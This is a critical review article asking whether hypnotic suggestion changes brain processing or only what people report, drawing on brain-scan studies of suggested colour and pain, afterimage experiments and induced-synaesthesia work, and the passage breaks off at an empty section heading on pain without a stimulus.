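# Whether hypnotic suggestion changes brain processing or only what people report

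## What hypnotic suggestion is and what it would mean for only the report to change

A hypnotic suggestion is a statement, made by a hypnotist in a setting described as hypnosis, that a person will experience something, such as seeing colour or feeling less pain. In one standard example, a woman looks at a pattern in shades of grey, the hypnotist tells her that it is in colour, and she says that she sees colour. What she says has changed, but it is harder to establish whether anything else has. Her brain may be processing the grey pattern differently, or she may be seeing what she saw before and describing it in the way the hypnotist wants. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues used brain scans to investigate this case in a study published in 2000.

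### Induction, suggestion and hypnotizability

A hypnosis session normally opens with an induction, which is meant to bring on hypnosis, then moves to the suggestions and ends with a closing phase (Zahedi, Lynn and Sommer, 2024, *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions*). Gélébart, Fouré and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding hypnotic consciousness*, used a fairly typical induction. Participants held out the left arm and stared at the thumb until the arm sank and their eyes closed. The hypnotist then talked about breathing out and letting the muscles relax, and counted from 20 while inviting them to become more absorbed. After this induction, which took a few minutes, the hypnotist suggested that the arm was turning as stiff as an iron bar and invited participants to try to bend it.

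How people respond to a hypnotic suggestion depends mostly on the suggestion itself and the person who hears it, and less on the induction that precedes it. Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion*, report that when an induction helps at all, people pass about 1.5 to 2 more suggestions on a 12-point scale. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, put the gain at around 10% and attribute it to the word "hypnosis".

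Some suggestions concern movement, such as hands drifting together or fingers that will not come apart. Others concern perception. A positive hallucination adds something absent, like colour in a grey picture, and a negative hallucination removes something present, like the pain of a hot probe. A posthypnotic suggestion is given during hypnosis but takes effect later, usually on a cue such as a clap. Experimenters like posthypnotic suggestions because the same person can do the same timed task with the suggestion on and then off, without having to lie back with closed eyes either time.

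People differ a great deal in how they respond to hypnotic suggestion, a trait called hypnotizability. Researchers score it by giving an induction and a standard set of suggestions and counting how many the person passes. By convention, according to Lynn and colleagues, about 15 to 20% of people count as high, another 15 to 20% as low, and the rest as medium. Scores are fairly stable over the years without deliberate training. A scorer can go by visible behaviour, such as whether the arm stayed straight, or by the person's own rating of how real the effect felt. Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, note that ratings may help to separate people who have the experience from people who are going along with the hypnotist. But a rating is still a report, so a high score cannot by itself show that more than the report has changed.

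Most brain studies recruit people from the two ends of the hypnotizability scale. *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience* screened 545 people, invited only those who scored 0 to 3 or 9 to 12 out of 12, and ended up with 72. Studies select this way because if a suggestion does nothing for most people, its effect will be hard to see in an average over everyone. Low scorers hear the same suggestion, so they serve as a comparison group. But the two groups also differ without any suggestion. Lynn and colleagues cite several studies in which highly hypnotizable people did worse on tests of short-term or working memory. A gap between high and low scorers may therefore reflect differences that were already there. Comparing highly hypnotizable people with themselves, with and without the suggestion, avoids that problem, but the results then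 apply to perhaps a fifth of the population.

### Report, experience and processing

The woman's report is what she says or signals with a button. Her experience is how the pattern looks to her. Processing is what her brain does with the light that reaches her eyes. In ordinary life these three match, and psychologists could hardly use reports if they did not, but mismatches are possible.

Processing can happen without experience. In continuous flash suppression, an experimenter shows a still image to one eye and flashes busy patterns at the other, and for a while the person sees only the patterns. Landry, Appourchaux and Raz (2014), in *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis*, review evidence that methods of this kind barely disturb the brain's processing of simple features in the hidden image, such as colour. Similar reports can also rest on different processes. In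 the stiff-arm experiment of Gélébart and colleagues, some participants' arms trembled and others' stayed still, although both groups described a similar loss of control. When questioned, those whose arms trembled said they had tried to bend the arm. The others said they had not tried, because bending it felt impossible or the command to move never started.

Suppose a scan finds activity in a colour region of the woman's brain after the hypnotist tells her that the grey pattern is coloured. She may be seeing colour. She may be knowingly imagining colour and saying she sees it because that is the expected answer. Or the region may be active without her experiencing any colour. The scan is consistent with all three. A scan that finds no change wouldn't settle what she experiences either, because her experience might depend on another region or on a difference too small for the scanner to detect.

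Evidence about brain processing can refute the claim that only the report has changed. Concluding that experience has changed also requires trusting the report, and brain data can make that trust more or less reasonable. If activity in the colour region rises with the vividness people describe, and is absent in those who say the suggestion failed, the simplest explanation is that people are describing what they see. This inference is not conclusive, because the same data are consistent with people describing vivid imagery.

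### Three accounts and what they predict

The report-only account holds that suggestion changes what people say while their experience, and the processing behind it, stay the same. Participants need not be cheating for this to happen. Experiments are full of demand characteristics, which are cues about which response is wanted, and participants who want to be helpful may pick up on these cues and comply. Corneille and Lush point out in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* that the psychiatrist Martin Orne first developed the idea of demand characteristics to address problems in hypnosis research.

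On the ordinary-means account, suggestion does change processing, but through means that people can also use deliberately, such as imagery or attention. Zahedi and colleagues, for example, propose that a responsive person mentally simulates the suggested sight or sound and reduces the weight the brain gives to incoming sensory signals. In *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, Palfi, Parris and colleagues test another version, called cold control theory. According to this theory, someone who hallucinates a buzzing mosquito intends to imagine the buzzing and does so in the usual way, but mistakenly believes she has no such intention, so the effect feels as if it simply happened to her. Hypnosis, in this view, changes her awareness of the intention without improving her ability to carry it out.

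On the special-means account, suggestion changes processing in ways that deliberate effort cannot match. Its appeal comes from striking individual cases. *Ongoing Dynamics of Peak Alpha Frequency Characterize Hypnotic Induction*, for example, credits highly hypnotizable people with extraordinary control over mental processes that are usually hard to regulate. Such control would be evidence for the account if the same people could not do as well when simply asked to try.

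The accounts make different predictions for four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Report-only | Ordinary-means | Special-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in a brain area specific to the stimulus, such as a colour region | Same as without the suggestion | Changes about as much as under deliberate imagery or attention | Changes more than deliberate effort can achieve |
| Performance that is hard to fake | No change | Changes as much as a deliberate strategy allows | Changes beyond that |
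| Early brain responses to the stimulus | No change | Change only as early as prepared attention or imagery can reach | May change earlier, or more strongly |
| People who pretend | Match hypnotized people on every measure | Differ if they only say the words; match if they really use imagery or attention | Fall short even when they try in earnest |

None of these tests is as clear-cut as it looks in the table. The psychologist Matthew Whalley, in *The neuroscience of hypnosis*, argues that brain imaging can sidestep the problem of demand characteristics, because researchers no longer have to rely on what people say. He is partly right, since nobody can change activity in a colour region just by saying "red". But a person can change it by imagining red, and an obliging participant who has guessed the purpose of the study may do that. Corneille and Lush give a cruder example, in which a participant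 produces a real rise in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, by biting her tongue. Activity in the expected brain region therefore counts against the report-only account but does not rule out the other two.

Performance tests help most when the suggestion should make people better at something, because pretending to be fast is much harder than pretending to be slow. Performance can also differ from what people report. *Can grapheme-color synesthesia be induced by hypnosis?* describes an attempt to use suggestion to induce a form of synaesthesia in which letters or digits evoke colours. The participants reported seeing colours but gained no advantage from them on behavioural tests. That result fits well with the report-only account, but also with the idea that participants produced some imagery that was too faint or came too late to help in the task.

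An experimenter has to compare suggestion with deliberate effort to tell whether hypnosis works by ordinary or special means. Palfi and colleagues explain that wording can bias this comparison. If it implies that hypnosis ought to work better, participants may hold back when asked merely to imagine, or may expect less of themselves, and hypnosis will then come out ahead for reasons unrelated to special powers. In a fair test, both conditions have the same goal, and the experimenter checks that participants expect equal success in each and that the deliberate version felt deliberate.

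Timing helps show whether only the report has changed, because a person can choose her words long after the brain's first response to a picture is over. If that response changes within about a tenth of a second of the picture appearing, her choice of words is unlikely to explain it. The change could still have an ordinary cause, though, since she can direct her attention before the picture appears.

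Simulators are participants, usually low in hypnotizability, whom the experimenter asks to fake being hypnotized. Corneille and Lush note that simulators can behave so much like hypnotized people that experimenters fail to tell them apart. This shows that the behaviour could be faked, but not that the hypnotized participants were faking it, as Orne himself insisted. Corneille and Lush also describe phenomenological control, the capacity to alter one's own experience to fit one's goals without noticing that one is doing so. If people have this capacity, a response to suggestion could involve both a wish to please the experimenter and a real change in experience.

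### The older dispute about a hypnotic state

For much of its history, hypnosis research centred on a different question, whether hypnosis is a distinct state of consciousness. One camp held that it is. The American Psychological Association's definition, which *The influence of experience and modality of presentation* quotes while noting that it has critics, still describes a state of focused attention and reduced awareness of the surroundings. The other camp explained hypnotic behaviour by the role people take on, their motivation and their expectations. Lynn, Kirsch and Hallquist take this second view in *Social cognitive theories of hypnosis*, though they allow that someone may yet find a reliable physiological marker of a hypnotic state.

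The search for a sign of a distinct hypnotic state has gone poorly so far. *The Existence of a Hypnotic State Revealed by Eye Movements* relied on a single 43-year-old office worker with the maximum hypnotizability score. In their 2020 review, Lynn and colleagues object that the 14 people in the comparison group had never been tested for hypnotizability, and that a later study with a larger sample of people high and low in hypnotizability found no such sign in the eyes. Lush and Dienes report that many researchers have now dropped the question because they don't consider it empirically useful within current theories.

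The state dispute is about whether an induction produces a distinct general condition. Resolving it would not settle whether one particular suggestion changes how the woman's brain processes the grey pattern. A distinct hypnotic state could exist and only make people readier to say what they are told, or the woman could change her visual processing through imagery without any such state. Someone can also reject the idea of a trance without thinking that hypnotized people are pretending. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos, a leading critic of the state view, thought that people change their own experience by directing attention and engaging in purposeful fantasy. According to Lush and Dienes, researchers on both sides now agree that reports of hypnotic effects reflect genuine changes in experience. The report-only account is therefore a minority view, but an experiment has to rule it out before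 the other two accounts are worth comparing.

### What the recording methods measure

Nearly all the brain evidence comes from three methods, whose strengths and limits De Pascalis (2024) reviews in *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability*. Positron emission tomography (PET) maps blood flow in the brain by tracking an inhaled or injected radioactive tracer. It locates active regions well, but each reading takes minutes, and the radiation limits how often a person can take part.

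Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also relies on blood. It detects the magnetic difference between haemoglobin with and without oxygen, from which researchers infer where nerve cells have been active. It can distinguish areas a few millimetres across, a finer resolution than PET's, but the blood takes several seconds to respond, so rapid steps in processing blur together.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity millisecond by millisecond through electrodes on the scalp. Averaging the signal over many presentations of a stimulus yields an event-related potential, the typical electrical response in the moments after the stimulus appears. EEG is poor at locating the source of a signal, because different patterns of activity inside the head can produce the same pattern on the scalp.

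All three methods are also limited to showing which regions are active while someone does or experiences something. They cannot show which of those regions are necessary for it, as De Pascalis stresses for brain imaging. A colour region that becomes active when the woman says she sees colour may be producing the colour she describes, or it may be active while another process produces it.

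## Brain scans of colour areas when people are told to see colour or grey

Some areas of the brain's visual cortex respond more strongly to coloured pictures than to grey ones. They lie on the underside of the brain, in two neighbouring folds called the fusiform gyrus and the lingual gyrus. Kosslyn and colleagues built their 2000 experiment around these colour areas. They reasoned that a person looking at grey could not activate a colour area by acting. If the area became active when a hypnotized person tried to see colour in the grey, something besides her report must have changed.

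### The experiment of 2000

Kosslyn and colleagues tested 125 people for hypnotizability and picked eight who had scored 10 or 11 out of 12 and passed a screening session. In that session, the researchers hypnotized the candidates, asked them to drain the colour from a coloured pattern and add colour to a grey one, and kept only those who reported doing both.

The pattern was a patchwork of rectangles, like a painting by Piet Mondrian. It came in a coloured version and a grey version with similar differences in brightness. In a PET scanner, participants looked at the coloured pattern and either saw it as it was or tried to see it in grey. They also looked at the grey pattern and either saw it as it was or tried to see it in colour. They did all four tasks both after a hypnotic induction and without one, and half of them did the hypnosis tasks first. Each scan took a minute.

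People who look at colour normally also see colour. This design separates the two, so researchers can test whether activity in a brain region changes with the pattern on the screen or with the pattern the participant is trying to see.

The team located the colour areas by comparing scans of people seeing the coloured pattern in colour with scans of people seeing the grey pattern in grey. Blood flow was higher for colour in several places, including one in the fusiform area on each side of the brain. The team averaged the blood flow within a 10 mm radius of each of these two places. The means below are in millilitres of blood per 100 grams of tissue per minute, scaled so that the average for the whole brain is 50.

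| Region | What varied | Colour | Grey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Pattern shown | 55.4 | 53.7 | 1.7 (3.2%) |
| Left | Pattern to be seen | 55.1 | 54.0 | 1.1 (2.0%) |
| Right | Pattern shown | 59.1 | 58.7 | 0.4 (0.7%) |
| Right | Pattern to be seen | 59.7 | 58.1 | 1.6 (2.8%) |

In the left hemisphere, the instruction to see colour had about two-thirds as much effect as real colour. These differences are small compared with the variation between people (standard deviation 4 to 5 ml), but the study compared scans of the same person.

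In the left colour area, the effect of the instruction depended on hypnosis (p < 0.003 for the interaction). The published t values, which are differences divided by their statistical uncertainty, imply that hypnotized participants had about 1.9 ml more blood flow when told to see colour than when told to see grey. Without hypnosis, the difference was about 0.3 ml, too small to distinguish from zero. Hypnosis changed blood flow mostly when participants were told to see colour. When they were told to see grey, blood flow was only slightly lower with hypnosis than without, and that difference could easily be chance. The left area therefore offers better evidence that hypnosis boosts colour than that it removes it. The 1.9 ml difference does not measure hallucinated colour alone, because it averages over both patterns, including the coloured pattern seen in colour.

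By contrast, blood flow in the right-hemisphere colour region rose when participants tried to see colour, whether or not they had gone through a hypnotic induction. The pattern on the screen made no reliable difference.

Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that the right region responds to mental imagery but the left one also needs hypnosis. They cited a 1998 study by Howard and colleagues, in which ordinary imagery of colour activated only the right fusiform area. In Harvard University's *Hypnosis found to alter the brain*, Kosslyn went further and said that hypnosis had changed conscious experience in a way that is impossible without it, which is a version of the special-means account.

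### Imagery as a rival explanation

Merely saying that one sees colour would not activate a colour area, so the study is good evidence against the report-only account, at least for these eight people. It does not rule out deliberate imagery. Blood flow in the right-hemisphere colour area also rose when participants visualized colour without a hypnotic induction, so imagining colour was apparently enough to activate that area.

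*Synaesthesia-type associations and perceptual changes induced by hypnotic suggestion* objects that participants in earlier work on suggested colour had around 30 seconds to create the hallucination. With that much time, they could have used mental imagery, and the results don't show whether they did.

Any argument for special means therefore depends on the left region, where imagery without hypnosis had no clear effect. But the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as in the induction. With hypnosis, the researchers asked participants to add colour to the pattern in front of them or drain colour from it. Without hypnosis, they asked them to "remember and visualize" the pattern in its other form. The researchers sensibly chose the milder wording to keep such responsive people from slipping into hypnosis. Yet remembering a coloured picture is easier than making a grey one look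 coloured, and a participant could do it while the pattern on the screen still looked grey. The comparison therefore did not meet Palfi and colleagues' condition for a fair test, that both versions have the same goal.

The way the team picked its participants also favoured hypnosis. All eight had already reported success at changing the colours after a hypnotic induction. Kosslyn and colleagues do not describe requiring participants to be good at visualizing the patterns without an induction. Participants therefore probably had higher expectations for the hypnosis condition when they entered the scanner.

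The published paper leaves open whether the effects in the right hemisphere come from ordinary imagery or from something peculiar to highly hypnotizable people. Low scorers might have helped to answer this. The team scanned eight of them, but they could not do the task and their blood flow showed no consistent pattern. Kosslyn called their results "just garbage" in the interview with Harvard University.

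### How the choice of regions affects the numbers

Kosslyn and colleagues used some of their scans both to choose the regions and to measure the effects inside them, which is circular. A search for places with a large difference between two conditions will favour places where chance has enlarged that difference, so measuring it again in the same scans will overstate it.

The search compared colour seen as colour with grey seen as grey. These conditions differ in both the pattern shown and the pattern people were told to see, so the difference between them is the sum of the two effects in the table. On the left, that sum is 1.7 + 1.1 = 2.8 ml. If chance inflated the sum, half of the inflation went into each effect. The 3.2% for real colour and the 2.0% for the instruction are therefore both likely to be too high, but separate data would be needed to estimate by how much.

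Comparing grey seen as colour with colour seen as grey avoids the problem, because neither condition was used in the search. It also sets the instruction against the picture. A region that responds mainly to the picture should have more blood flow when people look at colour and try to see grey, while one that responds mainly to the instruction should have more when they look at grey and try to see colour. Blood flow in the second condition minus blood flow in the first equals the instruction effect minus the picture effect. On the left, this difference is 1.1 − 1.7 = −0.6 ml, so the picture had the larger effect when scans with and without hypnosis are averaged. On the right, it is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 ml, so the instruction had the larger effect. The p value for the right-side difference was 0.01, which narrowly missed the 0.008 cutoff that the team had adopted to allow for multiple comparisons.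 This is the study's best evidence that what people try to see can outweigh what is in front of them, but hypnosis made no difference in that region.

The circularity probably does not bias the interaction with hypnosis on the left either. The team's description suggests that they searched for colour areas using scans from both the hypnosis and the non-hypnosis blocks. If so, chance would have inflated the colour difference by about the same amount in each block, and the gap between the blocks would be unbiased. Searching only the hypnosis scans would have exaggerated the interaction, but nothing in the published method indicates that the team did this.

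A more serious worry is that the right region may respond to imagining colour and hardly at all to seeing it. The search could have picked out such a region because its conditions differed in instruction as well as picture, and real colour raised the right region's blood flow by only 0.7%. The right region also lies 22 mm further forward than the left one. The contrast that Kosslyn and colleagues drew between the two hemispheres may therefore be a contrast between two different visual areas. A separate scan, in which people looked at the patterns with no instruction about how to see them, would have defined both regions better.

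The team's statistical threshold is a smaller problem. They searched the brain at a false-positive rate of about one in a thousand per location without correcting for the number of locations, which can easily produce a false positive somewhere. But both regions lie where earlier studies had found responses to colour, and the interaction with hypnosis comes from a later test on the regional averages. That test still depends on eight people, a small sample for claiming that hypnosis does something imagery cannot.

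### Suggestion without an induction

In *Suggested visual hallucination without hypnosis enhances activity in visual areas*, McGeown, Venneri and colleagues (2012) revisited the question with fMRI. They asked people to see colour in a grey image and shades of grey in a coloured one, with and without a hypnotic induction. Eleven of the participants were highly responsive to hypnosis and seven were not, according to *People Can Hallucinate Color at Will* (Dell'Amore, 2011).

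The highly responsive group reported that the colours changed in both tasks, with or without the induction, which helped only slightly. The other group could not do the tasks either way. Activity in several visual areas changed in line with what people reported.

These results support the claim that suggestion changes visual processing, but they remove much of the support for the claim that hypnosis makes the change possible. Kosslyn and colleagues had removed the induction and changed the instruction at the same time. McGeown and colleagues gave suggestions without an induction, and most of the reported effect remained. The difference in the left region in 2000 may therefore have come from asking people to change what they saw in one condition and to remember a picture in the other. Kosslyn told Dell'Amore that the new results reinforced his team's earlier work. They do reinforce the findings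 on activity in colour areas, but they count against his statement that such changes in experience are impossible without hypnosis.

*Suggested visual hallucinations in and out of hypnosis* (Mazzoni, Rotriquenz and colleagues, 2009) tested whether highly responsive people slip into a special hypnotic state as soon as they hear a suggestion, even without an induction, as someone who believes in such a state could argue. Thirty highly suggestible students and eight with low suggestibility rated how much colour they saw and described their state as normal, relaxed, hypnotized or deeply hypnotized. Only the highly suggestible students reported altered colours. They did so to a roughly similar degree with and without an induction, but described themselves as hypnotized only after the induction.

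This answers the objection if people know when they are hypnotized. But they may say they were "hypnotized" simply because they went through a procedure called hypnosis, and not use the word otherwise. The colour ratings are also reports, so without the brain scans by McGeown and colleagues, they would not count against the view that suggestion changes only what people report. Later sections cover studies that also separate suggestion from induction, but use the Stroop task, where researchers can measure speed and errors as well as reports.

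McGeown told Dell'Amore that participants "have no way of faking" the changes in colour-sensitive regions. But deliberate imagery could produce them here too, and Dell'Amore describes the task as trying to visualize colour. Comparing suggestion with and without an induction cannot show whether either has more effect than trying hard to imagine the colour.

The two scanning studies also produced different results when people removed colour. The philosopher David Bitter points this out in *Cognitive Impenetrability of Low-Level Perceptual Features* (2017), where he argues that suggestion does not change visual perception. In the 2000 study, activity in the left fusiform region was lower when hypnotized people tried to see grey than when they tried to see colour. In the study by McGeown and colleagues, Bitter reports, left fusiform activity increased for both suggestions. It is hard to interpret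 this activity as a measure of how much colour people see if it rises both when they add colour and when they remove it. Mental effort or close attention to the pattern would explain the increase at least as well.

Bitter finds a similar problem within the original results. Under hypnosis, the left region was about equally active when people looked at grey and tried to see colour as when they looked at colour and tried to see grey. If its activity tracked experience, those two experiences should have been alike, although participants were aiming for opposite ones. They may have only half succeeded, seeing something greyish but coloured both times. Bitter notes that the ratings collected by McGeown and colleagues are compatible with this explanation, but he rejects it, partly because people told that a blue image is red never report purple. That example is weaker than he thinks, because partly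 draining a colour makes it paler without changing its hue. The region's activity may also combine a response to the picture with a response to imagery, in which case the total would not correspond to experience at all.

Real colour raised blood flow in the left region, and Kosslyn and colleagues found no sign that this depended on hypnosis. Without hypnosis, the instruction to see colour or grey had no reliable effect there. Bitter bases another objection on a misreading of these results. He says that the region did not distinguish between coloured and grey patterns without hypnosis, and concludes that it is a poor marker of colour.

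No later scanning study appears to have repeated either experiment with a larger group or with colour areas located separately. Later research on suggested colour has mostly used EEG and tested only a few exceptionally responsive people, such as the two in *A Preconscious Neural Mechanism of Hypnotically Altered Colors*.

### Whether a hallucinated colour acts like a real one

Long before brain scanners, psychologists could check a report of hallucinated colour by asking about afterimages. Anyone with normal colour vision who stares at a red patch and then looks at a grey surface will see a greenish afterimage. A hypnotized person who hallucinates red on a blank card might see one too. The test is attractive because someone who doesn't know about afterimages wouldn't know what to fake.

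Elsea (1961), in *A Study of the Effect of Hypnotic Suggestion on Color Perception*, reviews four early tests of whether hallucinated colours produce afterimages. Binet and Féré reported in 1888 that a woman who had hallucinated red on white paper saw the complementary colour on the next sheet. In 1938 Erickson and Erickson obtained the expected afterimages from four of five students. Dorcus in 1937 and Hibler in 1940 did not find them. Hibler had asked his participants before hypnosis what they would expect to see after staring at a colour, and their answers under hypnosis matched those expectations. This is consistent with participants answering from their beliefs about afterimages, but asking them beforehand may also have planted the answers.

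Elsea ran a larger experiment with 64 girls from a state training school in Oklahoma. When he tested 40 similar girls on what they knew about afterimages, they gave one correct answer out of 160. He hypnotized 32 of the 64, half with a five-minute induction and half with one of at least 30 minutes, because critics could blame a failure on too light a trance. He also told half of the 64 which colours are opposites, to see whether knowledge alone would produce the right answers.

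Each hypnotized girl looked at a card for 30 seconds while Elsea suggested that it was red, blue, green or yellow. She then looked at a grey card for 15 seconds and picked whichever of four tinted discs best matched what she saw. The first card was grey for half of the girls and a colour other than the suggested one for the rest. The girls who were not hypnotized saw the same kinds of cards without suggestions, and Elsea scored each girl's choices against the colours suggested to a hypnotized partner.

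The hypnotized girls picked the afterimage of the suggested colour 14 times out of 128, the same as the others. Guessing would have given about 32. The grey cards provide the fairest comparison, because they had no colour to compete with the suggestion. With those cards, the hypnotized girls made the matching choice 9 times out of 64 and the others 11 times. Neither a long induction nor an explanation of opposite colours helped.

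The test could detect real afterimages. With red cards, 23 of 32 girls picked the afterimage of the actual card, compared with 8 expected by chance, and the number was above chance for every card colour. Only the yellow cards gave any sign that hypnosis interfered. With these, 11 of the 16 unhypnotized girls picked the right afterimage, but only 3 of the 16 hypnotized girls did. Elsea gave this little weight because the other three colours showed no similar difference.

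Elsea's result is good evidence that a suggested colour does not affect the eye as coloured light does, but it is weaker evidence against a change in the brain's colour areas. Researchers generally attribute afterimages to sensory adaptation, a loss of sensitivity after long exposure, and a hallucination that begins in the brain might never produce one. Reliable evidence that suggested colours cause afterimages would be more surprising. Fagin (2022), in *Hypnotically Induced Hallucinations Shape Perception*, a course for clinicians who use hypnosis, says that highly suggestible people who hallucinate red see the same aftereffect as people who look at real red. The course description gives no numbers and does not explain how the research ruled out prior knowledge of opposite colours, so the claim does not outweigh Elsea's experiment.

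Bitter describes a 1970 experiment in which Miller, Lundy and Galbraith projected a dim green number onto a bright red background. The number was invisible to the naked eye but easy to read through a green filter. After demonstrating this, the researchers asked hypnotized participants to hallucinate the filter. All of them reported a suitable colour change, but none could read the number. Most also described the background differently from how it had looked through the real filter.

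Participants' failure to read the number is weak evidence, because a real filter blocks much of the red light before it reaches the eye, and no change inside the brain can do that. Their descriptions of the background are more informative. They had just seen what a green filter does to red, so a vivid memory image could have supplied the right colour, though not the number. For most participants, it evidently did not supply the colour either.

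Experiments on suggested synaesthesia test only whether a hallucinated colour helps or hinders a visual task. *Training, hypnosis, and drugs* describes a study by Cohen Kadosh and colleagues in which four people with the highest possible hypnotizability score received the suggestion that each digit from 1 to 6 had its own colour. They then tried to detect colourless digits on coloured backgrounds. Their sensitivity dropped significantly, as one would expect if a digit that looks red is hard to see against red. However, participants could also have lowered their scores on purpose.

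*Can grapheme-color synesthesia be induced by hypnosis?* avoided that weakness by using hidden figures, which colours should make easier to find. Participants reported colours but were no better at finding the figures. The paper also describes a case in which suggestion seems to have removed existing colours. A woman who naturally saw colours when she looked at faces had trouble naming the colour of a face picture if it clashed with her own colour for that face. After a posthypnotic suggestion, the interference disappeared. An end to interference is hard to fake, unlike a drop in performance, but this was one unusual person, and she may have learned to ignore her colours while still seeing them.

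The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Synaesthesia-type associations and perceptual changes induced by hypnotic suggestion*, in which two of four highly hypnotizable participants said that they saw objects in the suggested colours. They named the colours accordingly at least part of the time, and the suggestion clearly affected their eye movements. The researchers took this as support for hallucinations that arise before awareness and without deliberate imagery. Eye movements are harder to control than words, so the result makes mere compliance less likely for these two people. But it does not show that they saw colour, because a well-learned link between an object and a colour could also guide where they looked.

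## Brain scans of pain regions when suggestion targets pain

Pain allows a better-controlled experiment than suggested colour does. An experimenter can keep a person's hand in water at 47 °C and change only what the hypnotist says about it. If activity in the brain regions that respond to pain then rises or falls, the water did not cause the change. People can also rate two aspects of pain separately, so a hypnotist can try to change one without changing the other.

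### Intensity and unpleasantness

The intensity of a pain is how strong the burning, pricking or stinging feels, and its unpleasantness is how much it bothers the person. The two normally rise and fall together, but Hofbauer (2002) points out in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Pain Perception and Its Alteration by Conscious State* that people react very differently to a heart attack and a bout of heartburn, even when they hurt about equally.

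Painful heat on the skin activates several regions of the cortex. The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip near the top of the brain, receives signals from the body, and some of its cells respond in proportion to the strength of a stimulus. The secondary somatosensory cortex is lower, close to the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain. The anterior cingulate cortex is toward the front of the brain's inner surface.

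Brain damage suggests that somatosensory cortex is involved in the intensity of pain and the cingulate in its unpleasantness. Hofbauer cites a patient whose stroke had damaged both somatosensory areas. When researchers aimed a hot laser at the affected arm, the patient felt no clear pain, only something unpleasant that was hard to locate or describe. Patients had weaker emotional reactions to pain after surgeons cut into the cingulate. To test the idea in healthy people, researchers had to change one aspect of pain without the other, and a laboratory in Montreal used hypnotic suggestion to do this.

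### Two experiments with hot water

In the laboratory's first experiment, *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and colleagues used PET to scan highly hypnotizable participants. *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* (Miltner, Franz and Naumann, 2024) reports that there were eight. Each participant lay in the scanner with one hand in water that was either neutral (35 °C) or painfully hot (47 °C). After an induction, the hypnotist suggested that the pain would be more or less unpleasant, without suggesting any change in its strength.

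Participants' ratings of unpleasantness changed as suggested, but their ratings of intensity did not. The hot water raised activity in the anterior cingulate more after the suggestion of high unpleasantness than after that of low unpleasantness (p < 0.05). Activity in primary somatosensory cortex did not differ reliably. *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (Rainville, 1998) reports slightly higher activity there after the suggestion of low unpleasantness, but chance could easily explain that difference.

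Hofbauer, Rainville and colleagues then tested suggestions about pain intensity in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* (2001). From 22 people, they chose ten who could reliably change how strong a pain felt. The ten had hypnotizability scores from 1 to 10, with a mean of 6.9, so not all were highly hypnotizable. The team set the hot water between 46 and 47.5 °C for each person, so that the participant rated the pain between 40 and 80 on a 100-point scale. Before a scan, the hypnotist suggested that the pain would feel stronger or weaker, then stayed silent while the hand was in the water. Half of the participants received the suggestions in the opposite order.

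The induction alone changed neither the ratings nor the activity in pain regions. The suggestions strongly changed the ratings (F = 22.89 for intensity, p < 0.001). Activity in primary somatosensory cortex was also higher after suggestions of stronger pain than after suggestions of weaker pain (t = 2.91, above the team's threshold of 2.5). In the anterior cingulate, the difference was below that threshold (t = 1.43).

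| Measure | Suggestions about unpleasantness | Suggestions about intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Rated intensity | No reliable change | Changed |
| Rated unpleasantness | Changed | Changed |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | No reliable change | Changed (t = 2.91) |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Changed | No reliable change (t = 1.43) |

### What the double dissociation adds

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation because one treatment changes region A but not region B, while another changes B but not A. It is harder to explain away than a single change.

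The simpler explanation for Rainville and colleagues' two experiments is that the suggestions changed how the brain handled pain, not only what people reported. Suggestions about unpleasantness affected the cingulate, and suggestions about strength affected somatosensory cortex, which are the regions that the injuries had linked to each aspect of pain. The unpleasantness result alone could have another explanation. People who hear that the water will be horrible could become more alert, or work harder to produce the expected answer, and this could make the cingulate more active while the pain stayed the same. But alertness and effort should have much the same effect whichever aspect of pain the hypnotist mentions, so the report-only account would need a different side effect to explain each result.

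The argument depends on the dissociation, which is weaker than it looks in the table. It compares two small groups from separate experiments. In the experiment on intensity, the cingulate changed in the same direction as somatosensory cortex but fell short of the threshold, and a real change could easily miss the threshold with only ten people. Establishing the dissociation would require testing directly whether the two regions changed by different amounts in the two experiments. Hofbauer reports only whether each region passed the threshold in each experiment.

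Suggestions about intensity also changed unpleasantness ratings (F = 11.58, p < 0.001), and the two ratings were closely correlated (r = 0.81). If activity in the cingulate reflects how unpleasant a pain feels, it should have changed clearly in this experiment too. Hofbauer argues that the cingulate matters most when unpleasantness depends on the meaning of the pain, and less when it follows from the pain's strength. That may be right, but he proposed it after seeing the result. It may also be that the cingulate becomes active when people carry out an instruction about their feelings, whether or not the feelings change.

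Rainville has some evidence against this alternative. In the first experiment, cingulate activity correlated with ratings of unpleasantness even after he controlled for differences between people and in rated intensity. However, the correlation combined scans from the high and low conditions. Because the ratings differed between those conditions, any region whose activity also differed between them would tend to correlate with the ratings.

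It is also unclear which suggestion changed activity in somatosensory cortex, because neither made a significant difference there when Hofbauer and colleagues compared it with hypnosis alone. Suggestions of stronger pain may have raised activity, suggestions of weaker pain may have lowered it, or both. The best sign of a true reduction came from secondary somatosensory cortex, where activity was lower after suggestions of weaker pain than under hypnosis alone (t = −2.6).

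Neither experiment asked people to change their pain deliberately without hypnosis, so neither can show whether hypnotic suggestion changes pain by ordinary means or special ones. Hofbauer notes that directing attention away from a painful stimulus also reduces activity in primary somatosensory cortex. *The subjective experience of pain* reports a brain-imaging experiment without hypnosis in which expecting milder pain reduced both the pain people felt and activity in primary somatosensory cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate.

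### Pain without a stimulus

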